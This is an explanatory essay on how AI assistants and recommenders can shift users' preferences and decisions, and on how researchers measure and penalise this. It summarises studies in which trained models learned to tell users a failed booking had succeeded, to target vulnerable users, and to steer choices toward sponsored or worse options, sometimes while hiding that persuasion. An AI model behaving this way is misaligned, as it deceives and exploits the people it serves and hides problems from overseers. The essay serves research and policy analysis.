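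For example, someone who once wrote "Please shorten this paragraph to 100 words" might now paste the paragraph and type "shorter". The second prompt leaves more decisions to the assistant, so the assistant's own tendencies may affect the result more. But the two samples may come from different people, and the study did not measure whether the later prompts were easier to predict.

Studies that follow the same users find that habits form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free ChatGPT service between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it. Users settled on a small set of phrases within a handful of conversations and applied them to a much wider range of tasks. Wording from their early conversations recurred 5 to 50 times more often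 later.

Zhu and colleagues describe an "agency paradox" in which people could type anything but explored little. Users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again, so the habits were not permanent.

One of their results seems to contradict Apple's. Users who tried more varied phrases at the start kept using the chatbot for longer, whereas voice assistant users with unusual requests tended to leave. But variety and unusualness are different measures, since a person can use many common phrases or repeat one unusual phrase. The technology may matter too, because trying new wording is more rewarding when the system understands it. Neither study can show that wording caused people to stay or leave.

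Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found even less change in individuals. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, and the complexity of a typical user's messages rose by only 6 to 10%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, but came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large and were visible from the start.

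Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that the chat dataset Zhu and colleagues used contains too many highly proficient users to represent the public. Both teams nevertheless agree that people's habits are hard to change.

A chatbot may therefore be able to anticipate a user's phrasing after only a few conversations because she words her messages in habitual ways, but this doesn't show that the chatbot gave her those habits. People's messages on Bing Copilot also didn't become simpler over time, although we would expect them to if users were adapting to a system that responds better to simple requests. To measure the chatbot's own influence, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to assistants that respond differently to the same wording.

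When people change how they ask questions, models also become harder to evaluate. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that most evaluations use a fixed set of prompts, but users change their prompts in response to the model. A new model may therefore perform better or worse in practice than its score on old prompts suggests.

### How training can reward changing the user

Users may become more predictable without anyone intending it, but training can also favour a model that makes them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender that is rewarded for correctly predicting what people will click. It can increase its reward by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

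They call the second outcome *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that a system's own outputs change its users or inputs. The change can be in who uses the system, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. The drop-out that Apple's researchers described would be a change of this kind. The change can also be a preference shift, in which the same people start to want different things.

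Such a shift is not always harmful. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so fewer of the collisions it predicts happen, which is its purpose. The problem arises when the maker wanted better predictions for the existing users, but training gives the same reward for accurate predictions about different users.

A reward over a long period makes it more profitable to change people. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each correct prediction and makes one prediction a day. If it leaves a user alone, it is right 60% of the time. If it first pushes her towards an option that is easier to predict, it is right only 50% of the time on the first day but 90% of the time afterwards. Over *T* days, the expected rewards are

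0.6*T* for leaving her alone, and 0.5 + 0.9(*T* − 1) for pushing her.

Leaving her alone yields more on a single day (0.6 against 0.5), but pushing her yields more over two days (1.4 against 1.2) and much more over 30 days (26.6 against 18). A system trained to maximise the 30-day total could learn to push her without representing manipulation as a goal.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to reward the system only for the immediate result. Changing the user would still raise future scores, so the incentive to change her remains, but training on immediate rewards is meant to keep the system from learning to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*, and say it is *revealed* when some change to the training lets the system learn to act on it.

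### When short-sighted training fails

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when this happens. In one, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and its opponent is its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

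Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to change future conditions, as the news recommender would by changing its readers. A program trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect.

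Programs with ordinary short-sighted training almost always defected. But many started to cooperate when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but a copy that cooperated regularly had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore tended to score 0 while defectors scored −0.5, so selection favoured it.

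Cooperation also arose without selection. Q-learning, a common learning method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it used no population and ignored future rewards. Its estimate of the value of cooperating now included the benefit of having cooperated a moment earlier, because the two usually occurred together.

The researchers then simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built some shift into the simulation, so the important result is that population-based training increased it.

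They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the copies through separate environments so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It largely worked in the small tests but failed on the simulated news site.

Software companies also select among versions of their products. Cursor's simplified reward, described at the start, counts only the user's immediate response to a suggestion. But if a company runs two models for a month and keeps the one with the higher acceptance rate, its choice also depends on how each model affected users over that month. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that this could favour a model that changes its users, even if its training reward covers only a few seconds. They did not test a commercial product, and most differences in acceptance rate could come from better suggestions.

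### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn to exploit users even when the reward comes after one or two messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

The researchers chose situations in which some users might reward bad behaviour. In one, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the model about a harmful habit, such as drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage these habits within a few rounds of training, although it had already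 been through safety training and had almost never done so before.

Most people would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, such as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

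A simple calculation shows why a small minority can have this effect. Suppose each user gives 1 point for an answer she likes and −1 for one she dislikes, and 2% like a harmful answer while the rest like a responsible one. The average rewards are then

- harmful answers for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- responsible answers for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- harmful answers only for the 2%: 1.

Targeting the minority improves the average by only 0.04, but it is still the best available strategy. An evaluation that averages over all users could easily miss this targeting. In the experiment, the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

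Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits, even when the safe examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples improved its scores on the standard tests, which could give its maker false confidence. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the error and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

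All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training can produce if such people exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common such people are or how often commercial assistants target them. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found a milder form of this effect with real people, in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead their raters. In a commercial example of the risk, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

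A model can also distort the record of what people like without changing their preferences. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers training in which people choose the better of two answers from the same model, and their reasons aren't recorded. If the model's best-written answers also tend to promote a brand, people will choose them for the writing, and the training may reward the promotion as well. The company would then appear to have evidence that users like advertising, although nobody had expressed a view on it.

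### Penalising changes in preferences

Another remedy is to predict how a system will change its users and penalise it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a method for recommenders. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ and an item as another list *x*. The value of the item to the user is

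*x* · *u*ₜ,

which is high when the item matches her current preferences.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method estimates them from past behaviour. A neural network learns to predict each person's next choice by first estimating her preferences from what she has seen and chosen before. Before any real person uses a proposed recommender, the researchers can let it interact with simulated copies of the users and see how their preferences would change.

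They also need to decide which changes are acceptable. One crude standard is the user's initial preferences, *u*₀, but this treats every change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second standard, the "natural" shift, which they define as the way preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random. The system then learns to maximise

*x* · *u*ₜ + *a*(*x* · *u*₀) + *b*(*x* · *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ),

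where *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ stands for the preferences after a natural shift, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the two additional terms. A recommender can no longer do well just by changing what the user likes, because its choices must also suit the person she was and the person she would have become.

The table shows how well four recommenders did with simulated users. Higher numbers mean a better match. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

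| Recommender | Match with current preferences | Match with initial preferences | Match with "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system provided the items that its users liked best at the time. But it had changed their preferences so much that they would have found the same items worthless at the start. The short-horizon system also changed users' preferences, but less.

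The penalty worked best with the long-horizon system, because a system that looks ahead can also plan to avoid shifting users' preferences. This complicates the advice to keep training short-sighted. The penalty also lowered the match with users' current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company might disagree.

The sum is not independent evidence that users were better off, since the penalised systems were trained to maximise the same three terms. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a system could increase its reward by changing users' preferences. They made users' choices less random in certain parts of the preference range, which gave the recommender an incentive to move users there.

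In practice, a company would not know its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the neural network's estimates, which Carroll and colleagues also tested. The estimates correctly ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, but understated the damage the unpenalised ones did. For one unpenalised system, which had trained on the network's simulated users, the estimated match with natural preferences was 1.48, while the true figure was −1.83. The method could therefore help a company choose between two systems, but it might make a harmful one look acceptable if the company had nothing to compare it with.

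The natural shift is also hard to define for an assistant, because a random completion in an email would be gibberish, whereas a random list of films is still usable. A holdout group would be a better standard and would avoid the need to simulate users, but the company would have to expose people to the assistant before it could measure the effect.

### Asking users how they want to change

A penalty for changing users can also block changes they want. Suppose the nurse wants to become a more confident negotiator. An assistant that drafted firmer letters might help her, and after a year she might ask for higher raises without its help. This would count as a shift relative to a holdout group, so a penalised system would learn to avoid it.

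In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to Carroll and colleagues' method. They argue that a system can tell welcome changes in a user's preferences from unwelcome ones only if it knows her *meta-preferences*, which are her preferences about her own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept his tastes fixed would go against his wishes.

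Ashton and Franklin add that people also care about how their preferences change. The nurse might be happy to become more assertive by practising with the assistant, but object if its maker had quietly adjusted her drafts to make her so.

One proposal is for a recommender to predict how an item would affect the user and ask for her consent before showing it. Film ratings do something similar when they warn viewers about violence. The system could also tell the user what it believes she likes, such as musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct it, so that its record of her tastes would not depend only on what she clicked.

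Ashton and Franklin offer an argument but no experiment. Consent for each item would be impractical for an assistant that makes a suggestion every few seconds. It would also require accurate predictions of how a single suggestion affects a person, which even Carroll and colleagues' simulation could not fully provide. It would be more practical to ask users about their general aims when they start using the assistant. The nurse could say that she wants to negotiate more firmly and keep her own writing style, and the company could check her letters against those aims as well as counting how many drafts she accepted.

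The nurse's answers could also change under the assistant's influence. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could shift people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones, apparently with those people's consent. After a year of the assistant's timid drafts, the nurse might say that she has never cared much about money.

A company could detect this more easily if it recorded people's aims before they received any suggestions, asked again some months later, and put the same questions to a holdout group. If users of the assistant had lowered their ambitions and the holdout group had not, the assistant would be the likely cause. The company could then show the nurse her earlier answer and ask whether she wants the assistant to follow that one or her current one.

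## When does influence become manipulation, and how common is it?

If the nurse asks her assistant to make her a firmer negotiator and it does, few people would call that manipulation. Most people would call it manipulation if a recruitment firm secretly paid the assistant's maker to make her less demanding. Many cases fall between these two, so any estimate of how common manipulation is depends on which of them one counts as manipulation.

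### How definitions differ

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation from philosophy and computer science. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat covertness, harm, incentives and intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum consider it the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people can't refuse an influence they don't know about. But the warnings about biased autocomplete described earlier made its influence less covert and didn't weaken it. Ashton and Franklin agree with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that manipulation can work even on people who know about it and understand its method. For example, someone may recognise that a colleague is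 using guilt to make her work at the weekend, and still agree.

Other accounts focus on how the influence works. The philosopher Robert Noggle describes three common views, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An assistant that falsely tells the nurse her offer expires tonight both tricks and pressures her. An assistant that gives her true reasons to accept but leaves out the reasons to refuse is harder to classify, because she still uses her reason, but only on the information the assistant selected.

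Some definitions also require *harm*. On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Some things that look like manipulation don't meet this condition. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they object greatly increases registrations, because changing a default takes effort. Some people consider this beneficial manipulation, while others reply that it harms people by replacing their own deliberation.

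To check whether training gives a system an *incentive* to influence someone, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path such as

assistant's output → user's preferences → reward.

The news recommender in the previous section has such a path, but an incentive does not make a system manipulative if the system never learns to act on it. A model can also manipulate without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

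*Intent* is the hardest feature to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. Under the more specific conditions Ashton has proposed, the system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. An outsider can rarely check what a language model foresees, but could check whether its behaviour adapts. If an assistant flatters customers while flattery increases sales and stops when it no longer does, the flattery probably isn't accidental.

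Marcia Baron argues that a person can have the intent needed for manipulation without consciously planning to manipulate, if they pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A company that rewards its assistant for every accepted job offer, and never checks how the assistant gets people to accept, might fit this description.

### One job offer, three assistants

Suppose three assistants each encourage the nurse to accept the hospital's offer. The first does so because most letters in its training data were acceptances. The second does so because a recruitment firm pays the assistant's maker to promote the firm's vacancies. The third has hidden instructions from the hospital to get her to accept the lowest possible salary. The table applies the tests to each assistant.

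| Test | Accidental lean | Sponsored recommendation | Instructions to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it covert? | Usually, and even the maker may not know | Yes, unless she knows who paid and what the payment changed | Yes |
| Does it bypass reason? | Not necessarily, but she may never compare the options | Depends on the claims and omissions | Depends on the tactics |
| Does it harm her? | Possibly | If a better job was available | Probably, since the hospital gains what she loses |
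| Is there an incentive? | Only if training rewards acceptance | For the company, and for the model if training passes it on | For the hospital, and for the model if it has a score to maximise |
| Is there intent? | No | The company intends to promote the job | Yes |

The accidental lean is not manipulation under the definition given at the start, because it serves nobody's aim. Following the hospital's secret instructions clearly is manipulation, and so is the sponsored recommendation if the payment shapes the advice without her knowledge.

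Unintended bias in an assistant's suggestions can still cost users money. Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* describes 325,000 tests in which 13 models chose flights, health insurance or graduate courses for 32 fictional users. The prices were fixed, but the models could see the users' financial and personal details. Eight of the 13 systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same request. The average difference reached $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

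Nobody had instructed the models to do this. They may have learned that rich people tend to buy more expensive things, which is a reasonable prediction but a poor basis for advising someone who has asked for a cheap flight. The influence is covert and costs money, but no one appears to have intended it. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would therefore exclude it, even though a user who followed the advice would still pay an extra $198. The test users were invented, so the results do not show how many real people would have accepted the recommendations.

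### A hidden aim in ordinary advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant of the third type on 233 people. The journal PNAS published the experiment on 14 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

Each participant worked through three imaginary problems, either financial ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. In the financial problems, the worse options were a product resembling an online scam, one that exceeded the user's needs and budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. In the emotional problems, the worse options were to avoid the problem, vent without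 reflection or blame oneself.

Participants rated the options, exchanged messages with an assistant based on GPT-4o over at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One group had a neutral assistant instructed to help the user. Another had an assistant with hidden instructions, under which it earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best. A third group had the same assistant, but its instructions also listed established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a worse option or to the best one, according to the 2025 version of the paper.

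| Assistant | Financial: to a worse option | Financial: to the best option | Emotional: to a worse option | Emotional: to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the rate of switching to worse options by about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives the neutral group's financial figure as 35.8%, which is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The abstract's figures would make the financial gap about 27 points, which is still large. These gaps measure the difference from a neutral assistant, so they are not flip rates.

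Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the PNAS version, the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 points in financial problems and 20 in emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) wrongly describes this as people choosing bad options "five to eight times more often". If 28% of people choose badly, the odds are 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.39. Multiplying those odds by five gives about 1.94, or a probability of 1.94/2.94 ≈ 66%, so people would choose badly about 2.4 times as often.

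Giving the assistant a list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. But even the assistant without the list had each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant with a mild commercial preference would have the same effect.

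The tactics did make people more suspicious. In the financial problems, with about 39 people in each group, 28.9% (roughly 11 people) mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked about them when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% (roughly 5) when it had only the hidden aim and none when it was neutral. Most participants still considered the assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who used the assistant with a hidden aim and 97.5% of those who used the neutral one. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore miss the problem.

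Participants were choosing for imaginary people and lost nothing if they chose badly. They also had only descriptions of unbranded products, without the reviews and price comparisons a real shopper could look up. In real life, people might resist more because they would bear the consequences, or less because they already trust an assistant they use every day.

IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a much larger experiment that used real money. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro or read fixed information. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used such tactics in 8.8% of responses, and some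 participants' beliefs still shifted. The model was most effective on financial decisions and least on health.

The researchers found no clear relationship between how often the model tried manipulative tactics and how much it influenced people. Software that scans conversations for guilt trips could therefore give a clumsy but harmless assistant a worse score than one that is more effective at influencing people. It would also miss an assistant that influenced people by emphasising some true facts and omitting others.

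### What a sponsor can buy

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* more directly examined the real purchases that advertisers want to influence. Regular readers of e-books chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

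One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page, as many online shops do. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In a second, it was instructed to persuade people to choose them. A third version disclosed the persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in a fourth the chatbot was instructed to conceal it.

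| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of books that people correctly identified as promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. People who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. When the chatbot used persuasion without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed bias, but on average 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored.

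Talking to a chatbot instead of using a search engine made no significant difference by itself, but the instruction to persuade added 34.4 points. The five models did not differ significantly in any version, so the result does not depend on one company's product. The labelled version was not significantly less effective than the unlabelled one, but this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because the researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart.

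The chatbots promoted the sponsored books mostly by describing the alternatives less favourably. They praised sponsored books in emotional or superlative terms almost every time, but users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added doubts about other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. Manipulation is still worth looking for in what an assistant says about the options it does not recommend. Outright invention was rare, and only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others.

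It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. The paper interprets this as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so the choice evidently meant little to them. Someone choosing a mortgage might resist persuasion more, but would also lose more if it worked.

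By the tests described above, the concealed version is the clearest case of manipulation because it served the sponsor's aim and the researchers designed it to escape notice. It was less effective than the open version. To avoid detection, the models personalised their praise less and gave the other books fuller descriptions. A sponsor may therefore have to give up some influence to keep its promotion hidden, but even the concealed version made people far more likely to choose sponsored books than ordinary placement did.

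### Advertising in assistants

Advertising has started to reach commercial assistants. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertising.

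An advertisement under an answer is closer to the placement version of the book experiment than to the persuasion version, so the experiment gives some reason to expect a modest effect. The risk increases if the advertiser's payment also influences the answer, because a user cannot scroll past a sentence in the middle of advice she asked for as she could a banner.

Some models change their advice when they have a sponsor. In *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI*, Ryan Liu of Princeton told Yashee about a study he co-authored on conflicts of interest in chatbots. When the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, all but one of the models recommended them to people in financial trouble more than 60% of the time.

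The models also treated rich and poor users differently. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro recommended an expensive sponsored product to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income ones. Low-income users generally received better deals, but some models gave high-income users the better deals in some settings. A company that tests its assistant with only one type of customer could easily miss such a difference.

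Research on investments suggests that some people would follow bad sponsored advice even if they could have chosen well alone. Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg (2026) at the University of Bayreuth studied choices in which one investment was clearly worse than another. Greubel says that biased AI recommendations can discourage people from taking the best option. Herweg adds that it is not enough to tell customers that AI is being used, because what matters is the system's objectives and the economic interests behind it.

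### How often it happens in real conversations

Experiments show what an assistant can do when researchers give it a hidden aim, but not how often manipulation happens in ordinary use. The largest relevant dataset comes from Anthropic, which in January 2026 published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for *disempowerment* rather than manipulation as such. It defines disempowerment as a conversation leading a person to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values.

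Suppose the nurse asks whether the hospital is exploiting her. If Claude says yes without good evidence, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her that pay should matter more than living near her family, it may distort her value judgements. If it drafts an angry letter that she sends unchanged and later regrets, it has distorted her actions.

Anthropic excluded purely technical conversations and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. The company could see only parts of people's lives, so it measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make such harm more likely. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations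 for each type.

The potential for disempowerment varied with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic found it in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5.6% of those about health, but in almost none about software. It also tended to be more severe when users were in a crisis, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. An average over all conversations therefore underestimates the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss a troubled relationship.

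Most of these conversations would not count as manipulation under at least one test. Users typically asked Claude to tell them what to do, write their messages or confirm that they were right, and it complied. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, Claude agreed with speculative claims too readily. Nobody had given it a hidden aim, and its influence mostly followed the direction the user had already taken. Its agreement could still do harm, so a safeguard against hidden sponsors would not be enough by itself.

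Among users who chose to give feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or taken a distorted action, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Ratings are therefore least useful when a person's beliefs have changed the most, because she judges the advice using beliefs she got from it.

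The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. People may have started to discuss more personal matters, or the mix of users who give feedback may have changed. Users may also have complained less about ordinary failures as models improved, which would increase the share of all other feedback.

### Why these rates do not prove harm

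A classifier that looks for something rare can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 conversations is severe, and that the classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the others (invented figures). In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 500. The reported rate would be about 1 in 1,050, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. Anthropic checked its classifiers against human ratings, but people may disagree about whether a value judgement is really someone's own.

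Even a correct classification does not show that Claude made anyone worse off. If the nurse already believed that the hospital was exploiting her, she might have sent an angry letter without help. Measuring Claude's effect would require a comparison group, such as people who discussed the same problem with a more cautious version of Claude. Anthropic lists randomised trials, interviews and multi-session studies among the ways to improve on its analysis.

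The rates could also be too low, because a classifier that reads a single conversation can miss a paid bias as easily as the nurse can. An investigator would have to compare many conversations or inspect the assistant's instructions and training to find one. Anthropic's data also come from one company's consumer product, so they show little about assistants with advertising or instructions from a shop.

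### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Companies may not sell, provide or use a system that employs subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if several further conditions also hold. An authority has to establish

- that the system used a technique of this kind;
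- that its objective or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- that it caused them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The phrase "objective or effect" means a company cannot escape the ban merely by saying it did not want to distort anyone's behaviour. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, adds that the company need not have intended the harm. But the technique must be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which makes the ban hard to apply to a bias in an assistant's suggestions that nobody knew about. The same recital says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

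The condition about the decision requires knowing what people would have done otherwise. Experiments can't establish this for an individual, but they can provide a probability. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them and 26.8% when it only placed such books first. Among the people who chose one after persuasion, the share who did so because of the persuasion was therefore at least

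(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%.

It would be higher if the persuasion had also put some people off sponsored books. So a particular shopper in this group would more likely than not have chosen differently without the persuasion. A court may or may not accept this reasoning.

None of the studies described here would meet every condition. Choosing the wrong e-book is not significant harm. The PNAS participants considered options that could be harmful in real life, but only for imaginary people. A payday loan could do serious damage, but the study of sponsored loans tested what the models recommended, not whether anyone borrowed. The law seems to fit best when a company deliberately uses deceptive advice to sell something dangerous or ruinously expensive. It offers less protection against many small influences that each cost a user a few dollars.

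### The developers' own rules

AI developers' published rules cover some kinds of influence that the law does not. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Influencing someone in a way that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing counts as a warning sign. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not steer users to serve the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission.

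Such rules work best against influence that the model can detect. It cannot disclose an unintended bias that it has not detected, such as the agent's own habits in the Anthropic trial. Models also do not always follow the rules. In the book experiment, models from both companies concealed their persuasion when the researchers told them to, and the five models' effects did not differ significantly.

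Google DeepMind (2026) has added a different type of safeguard to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The safeguard is an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which helps the company track whether people could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour. The threshold concerns a model's capabilities, so an assistant could stay below it and still recommend an overpriced flight.

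Herweg wants the law to require providers to align AI advice with their customers' interests and to have auditors check it. The book experiment suggests one way to check. An auditor could have the assistant's maker assign sponsors to comparable products at random, then compare how often people choose each product with and without a sponsor. This would show the effect of the payment even if every sentence in the conversation were true and no customer noticed anything wrong.

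## Does the power to override protect the user?

The analysts in the Anthropic trial were all free to reject the agent's advice, but they chose what it favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions. The power to override an assistant therefore doesn't automatically protect users. Whether it does depends on what they can override and what has to happen before they do.

### Four kinds of override

The nurse could override her assistant in four ways, and each leaves some of its influence in place.

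| Override | What the nurse does | What can still influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting one suggestion | Deletes the drafted acceptance | The idea of accepting, and every later draft |
| Editing it | Raises $73,000 to $76,000 | The figure she started from and the points the draft left out |
| Switching off suggestions or personalisation | Turns off drafted replies, or stops the assistant from using her old emails | Views she has already formed and, if only personalisation is off, the model's usual lean |
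| Changing the stated aim | Tells the assistant to ask for $80,000 and commit her to nothing | A sponsor, hidden instructions or habits from training |

Coding agents offer users several kinds of control. According to Anthropic, people can stop or redirect Claude Code whenever they want. By default, it can read files but must ask before it changes anything. Users can also grant standing permission for routine tasks.

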